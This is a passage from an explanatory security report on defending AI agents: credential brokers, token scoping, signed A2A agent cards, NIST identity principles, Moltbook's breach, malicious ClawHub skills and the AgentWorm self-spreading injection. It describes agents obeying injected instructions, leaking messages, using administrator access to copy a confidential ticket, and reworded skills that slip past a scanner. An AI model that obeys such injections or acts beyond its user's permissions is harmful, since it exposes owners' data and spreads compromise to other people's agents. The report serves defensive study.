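One approach is to give the agent tokens that expire quickly and allow only what the task requires. In the Cline incident, almost three weeks passed between the malicious issue and the tampered release. If the thief took the token around the time of the issue, as seems likely, a one-hour token would have expired before the release. With a narrower token, the thief could have tampered only with test versions, which presumably have fewer users.

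Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who acts immediately. The altered files in Cline's nightly job could have published a release while the job was still running. These tokens also need a system to issue new ones, and that system holds a more powerful credential. If the system fails overnight, the agent stops working. Some services offer only a single key with full access, which the owner can't narrow.

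A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a key, such as "list today's invoices". The broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. The key never enters the agent's context window or files, so the agent can't reveal it. With a broker, the agent in Okta's tests that put all its passwords into a web form would have had no passwords to enter.

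The broker has to run somewhere that the agent's commands can't reach, unlike the programs that held the credentials in Guan's attack on Copilot. It must also restrict where it sends each key. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent request a page from the attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there.

An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the key through the broker. If the broker lets the agent send email, a stranger's instruction can make the agent send the designer's private messages to someone else. Stricter checks on recipients would help, but they would also block the first message to every new client. The attacker does lose access once the owner disconnects the agent, whereas a stolen key works until someone cancels it. But the owner has to set up every service separately, and the broker becomes a valuable target because it holds all the keys.

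Some attacks work without a stolen key. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, the agents used an administrator's access to copy a confidential ticket for an ordinary user. A broker would have prevented this only if it had limited the agents to what that user could see. That limit would also have stopped them from using other customers' tickets to help solve the problem.

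## Defences between agents and across platforms

An owner can run her agent in a sandbox and keep its keys in a credential broker. But she can't tell by herself whether a message really came from the agent named as its sender, who runs that agent, or whether a worm has recently infected it. To check any of this, she needs a protocol that both sides use or a platform that they both trust.

### Proving who an agent is

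Many agents identify themselves with an API key or similar token. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the American government's standards institute, such a token doesn't prove identity because any person or program with a copy can use it.

A2A (short for Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets agents from different developers send each other tasks, supports a stronger method. Each agent publishes a card, a small file that lists where to send requests, how to log in and what the agent can do. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework that supports A2A, explains that an attacker who alters a card can redirect requests to another machine or remove the login requirement. A digital signature exposes such changes. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the steps:

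1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. The publisher signs this text with a private key and attaches the signature to the card.
3. The recipient puts the card into the same standard form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If even one character of the text has changed, the check fails.

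An encrypted connection protects the card only in transit, whereas the signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it on.

But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a software vendor, reports that under the specification, signing cards is optional and recipients should verify any signatures that are present. An attacker could therefore delete the signature, and a recipient that accepts unsigned cards would not notice. The attacker could also sign a false card with their own key and tell the recipient to fetch the public key from their own server. That signature would be valid, so the recipient also needs a list of publishers it trusts. A company can keep such a list for its suppliers, but nobody has one for the 2.9 million agents registered on Moltbook.

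### Proving what an agent may do

An agent may also need to prove that its owner has allowed it to do something. If the designer gives her agent the password to her accounting service, the service can't distinguish the agent from her. With OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, she logs in herself and approves one kind of access, such as reading invoices. The service then issues a token for that access, which can expire within the hour. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to its owner's, so that records show which of them acted. It also recommends an extension that ties a token to a secret key held by the agent, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

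Delegation is harder when one agent passes work to another. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the original limits along the chain and narrow them at each step. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator's agent recruited a second agent to copy a confidential ticket. A token that only recorded whose authority the agents were using would have allowed this, because the administrator could open every ticket. Preventing it would have required a token that covered only the ticket she had asked the first agent to process.

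Setting such narrow limits requires knowing in advance what the agent will need. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set these limits when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable", but they do not answer the question.

### What this would have changed on Moltbook

The tokens in Moltbook's open database let anyone post as any agent. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), written for the login company Okta, gives the example of a hijacked popular agent promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. Kirk calls traditional identity systems unfit for autonomous agents and recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which Okta's products help to manage. But NIST points out that existing standards already allow such tokens, so the problem is mostly that people don't use them.

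Short-lived tokens would have helped only after Moltbook closed the database, because until then an intruder could have read each new token as the site issued it. Signed posts would have given better protection. Each agent would have kept its private key on its own machine, and Moltbook would have stored only the public keys, which can't be used to sign anything. Agents that checked signatures would also have noticed if someone had edited a post. But visitors could also change the database, so agents would have needed to get the public keys from somewhere else in case an intruder had replaced them.

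Signatures would not have protected the email addresses or the OpenAI keys in private messages, or stopped one person from registering hundreds of agents, each with a valid key. They also would not have removed the scams and prompt injections that researchers found on the forum, since an attacker can sign posts from his own account.

### Valid signatures on malicious messages

In the AgentWorm experiment, Alice was a genuine agent and Bob had correctly identified it as the sender of the message. A valid signature would have shown that the text came from Alice's key and that nobody had altered it on the way, but not that Alice's owner wanted to send it or that it was safe to follow. The signature might even have made Bob more likely to comply. As the worm spread, each newly infected agent would have signed the next message with its own valid key.

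Signatures would be more useful after an outbreak. If agents kept signed messages, investigators could trace which agents had infected which, warn the owners and suspend the infected agents' keys. With unsigned messages, an infected agent could deny sending a message or blame another agent.

NIST's identity project has so far produced principles but no tested system. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues focused on companies' own agents and left "external agents from untrusted sources" for later, a category that would cover most of what an agent meets on Moltbook. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, responded to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. It warned that people and agents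 expect finer control than identity systems yet provide.

In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with three co-authors. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies', but NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term American federal agencies must now use for AI.)

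The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also building on existing ones. One of its working groups adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of best practices based partly on OAuth, and has since replaced it with a newer draft.

### Vaccinating and isolating agents

Since a signature can't show whether an agent is infected, some researchers have tried to stop malicious instructions as they spread through a team. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) gave agents false memories of safely handling a malicious instruction. These memories reduced the spread, but the agents tended to cooperate less well, which is the "tax" in the title. An agent that has learned to distrust odd requests from other agents will probably refuse some legitimate ones too.

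This method requires write access to every agent's memory. A company has that access to its own agents, but Moltbook doesn't have it to agents that belong to other people. If the site asked those agents to install a protective memory, it would be encouraging them to accept lasting changes from outside, which is the behaviour AgentWorm exploits.

*G-Safeguard* (2025) treats a team's messages as a network, uses a trained model to pick out agents that seem compromised, and cuts the links through which they reach the others. It does not alter the agents' memories. The method requires a view of the whole conversation. Moltbook's operator can see messages on the forum, but not those an infected agent might send to others on Telegram or Discord.

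False alarms also matter more in a large population. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents each time it checks them. A team of eight would have about an 8% chance of a false alarm per check (1 − 0.99⁸), and a person could investigate it. Among 40,000 agents, the same detector would flag about 400 healthy ones per check. If only one agent was infected at the start of an outbreak, at least 99.7% of the alarms would be false.

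The detector would also have to be fast. With five contacts per cycle, AgentWorm dies out in the SIS model only if owners or the detector clean or isolate more than 76% of infected agents in each cycle. A detector that found half of them would slow the outbreak but not end it. The worm's messages might also be hard to detect, since Bob mistook Alice's for a routine administrative request.

Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data, so it doesn't need to detect which agents are infected. However, it requires a hierarchy, which a public forum lacks. Results from small teams are therefore a reasonable guide for a company that runs all the agents involved, but a poor one for open platforms.

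### What Moltbook and ClawHub changed

After the January breach, Moltbook closed its database and cancelled every agent's token. Its controls on posting are weak. By February, an agent had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to filter out unwanted users, before it could post. *When Agents Talk* reports that people could get past it by hand or with a language model, and then post through agents' accounts with ordinary software, so passing the test doesn't show that an account belongs to an agent.

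The site also limits how often an account may post, but Exame found three accounts posting far more often than the public limit allowed. Even a strictly enforced limit would do little if it applied to each account. Owners had an average of 88 agents each at the time of the breach, so the average owner could have posted 88 times as much as the limit allowed one account. A limit for each owner would work better, but Moltbook would have to know who owns each agent. Only 7.3% of its registered agents have a verified owner.

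No published comparison isolates the effect of these measures, but a few prolific accounts still dominated Exame's sample from June to September.

ClawHub removed the malicious skills that Koi had reported and began screening new ones, but Zhang and colleagues found no mandatory review and no check of publishers' signatures. Users can't rely on a skill's popularity either. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found open OpenClaw control panels, published a harmless skill on ClawHub that contacted his server. Kirk reports that O'Reilly inflated the skill's download count, and many real users then downloaded it.

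It is unclear how much the screening has helped. The share of malicious skills in Koi's audits fell during February, but only because the marketplace grew quickly. Measuring the effect of screening would require auditing the marketplace with the same method before and after it began. Elsewhere, *MalSkills* found malicious skills on three marketplaces that already claimed to screen.

### Why scanners miss reworded skills

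Hermes Agent's scanner checks each new skill against more than 65 rules for dangerous patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that the scanner blocked the original versions of AgentWorm but found no problems in any of their three reworded versions.

The instruction to spread passed the scanner in every trial. The scanner could not have caught it, because it contained no commands, only ordinary prose that might appear in any skill's directions. More rules would catch more wordings, but an attacker can download Hermes for free and keep rewriting a skill until it passes.

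A model that reads for meaning might do better. In the same trials, agents saved the version that fetched instructions from a server 70% of the time, even after the scanner had approved it, compared with 80% for the other two versions. With only 20 trials of each, this difference could easily be chance. Adapted attacks have also beaten classifiers that read for meaning.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces analyse every skill before publication, give each one only the permissions it needs, and require publishers to sign their work. Signatures would stop outsiders from replacing someone else's skill with an altered version. They would also help a marketplace remove all of a dishonest publisher's skills at once, which would have been useful when twelve accounts published 1,184 malicious skills. But a banned publisher can return under a new name if accounts are easy to create. A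 signature also covers only the skill file. Moltbook's own skill has agents fetch new instructions from its server at every check-in, and those instructions could change after a reviewer had approved the skill.

Permissions would be harder to get around by rewording. A weather skill without access to the file that holds the owner's keys can't read them, however innocent its instructions sound. But the permissions must also apply to whatever the agent does on the skill's behalf, or the skill's instructions could tell the agent to read the file.

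### Who should bear the cost?

Owners are the obvious people to protect their agents, since they choose what the agents can reach, but they don't bear all of the harm when an agent is compromised. An agent that carries AgentWorm without symptoms, for instance, infects other people's agents without causing its own owner any trouble. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 backups and active deployments, and none had the sandbox switched on.

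Model developers can protect many owners at once by training models to resist injected instructions, and the large differences between models show that this helps. But this protects only people who choose those models, and many OpenClaw users choose others.

A marketplace is the only party that sees all of its skills before anyone installs them, but careful review takes a lot of time. ClawHub grew by about 7,800 skills in roughly the first half of February. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken almost 2,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for two weeks. A marketplace could charge publishers for review, but a fee would discourage hobbyists who share useful skills for free.

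Framework developers can do the most for the least money, because one change to a default setting reaches every new installation. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to switch the sandbox on by default and let owners opt out, instead of requiring them to opt in. In the SIS model, with five contacts and 5% cleaning per cycle, AgentWorm's average success rate leads to about 38,600 infected agents out of 40,000. If 90% of owners kept a sandbox that prevented their agents from catching or spreading the worm, the number would fall to about 3,300. The worm would survive among the agents whose owners had opted out, but most owners would be safe from it without doing anything.

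This estimate is optimistic because an agent in a sandbox may still repeat an instruction before its session ends. A new default also doesn't help owners who never update or who copy someone else's settings. Of seven community templates for running OpenClaw in Docker, a system for isolating programs, one restricted the agent's commands and none turned on OpenClaw's own sandbox.

The main objection is that secure defaults make agents less useful. Kirk quotes O'Reilly, who observes that an assistant like OpenClaw is valuable because it breaks the usual rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. A sandbox that discards every change would delete the designer's notes each evening. If she had to approve each action, she might start approving them without thinking. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person accepts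 one.

The objection is a better reason to improve the defaults than to keep the present ones. Owners who need more access can grant it, but owners who have never heard of prompt injection won't know there is a protection to switch on. Google accepted a similar drawback when it stopped Gemini CLI from trusting folders automatically. NIST argues that for consumers' agents the "secure path" must also be the "easy path". OpenClaw would therefore need a sandbox that keeps the designer's notes and still protects the files that control her agent. Otherwise she would have a good reason to turn the sandbox off. Zhang and colleagues did not test how many owners would do so.
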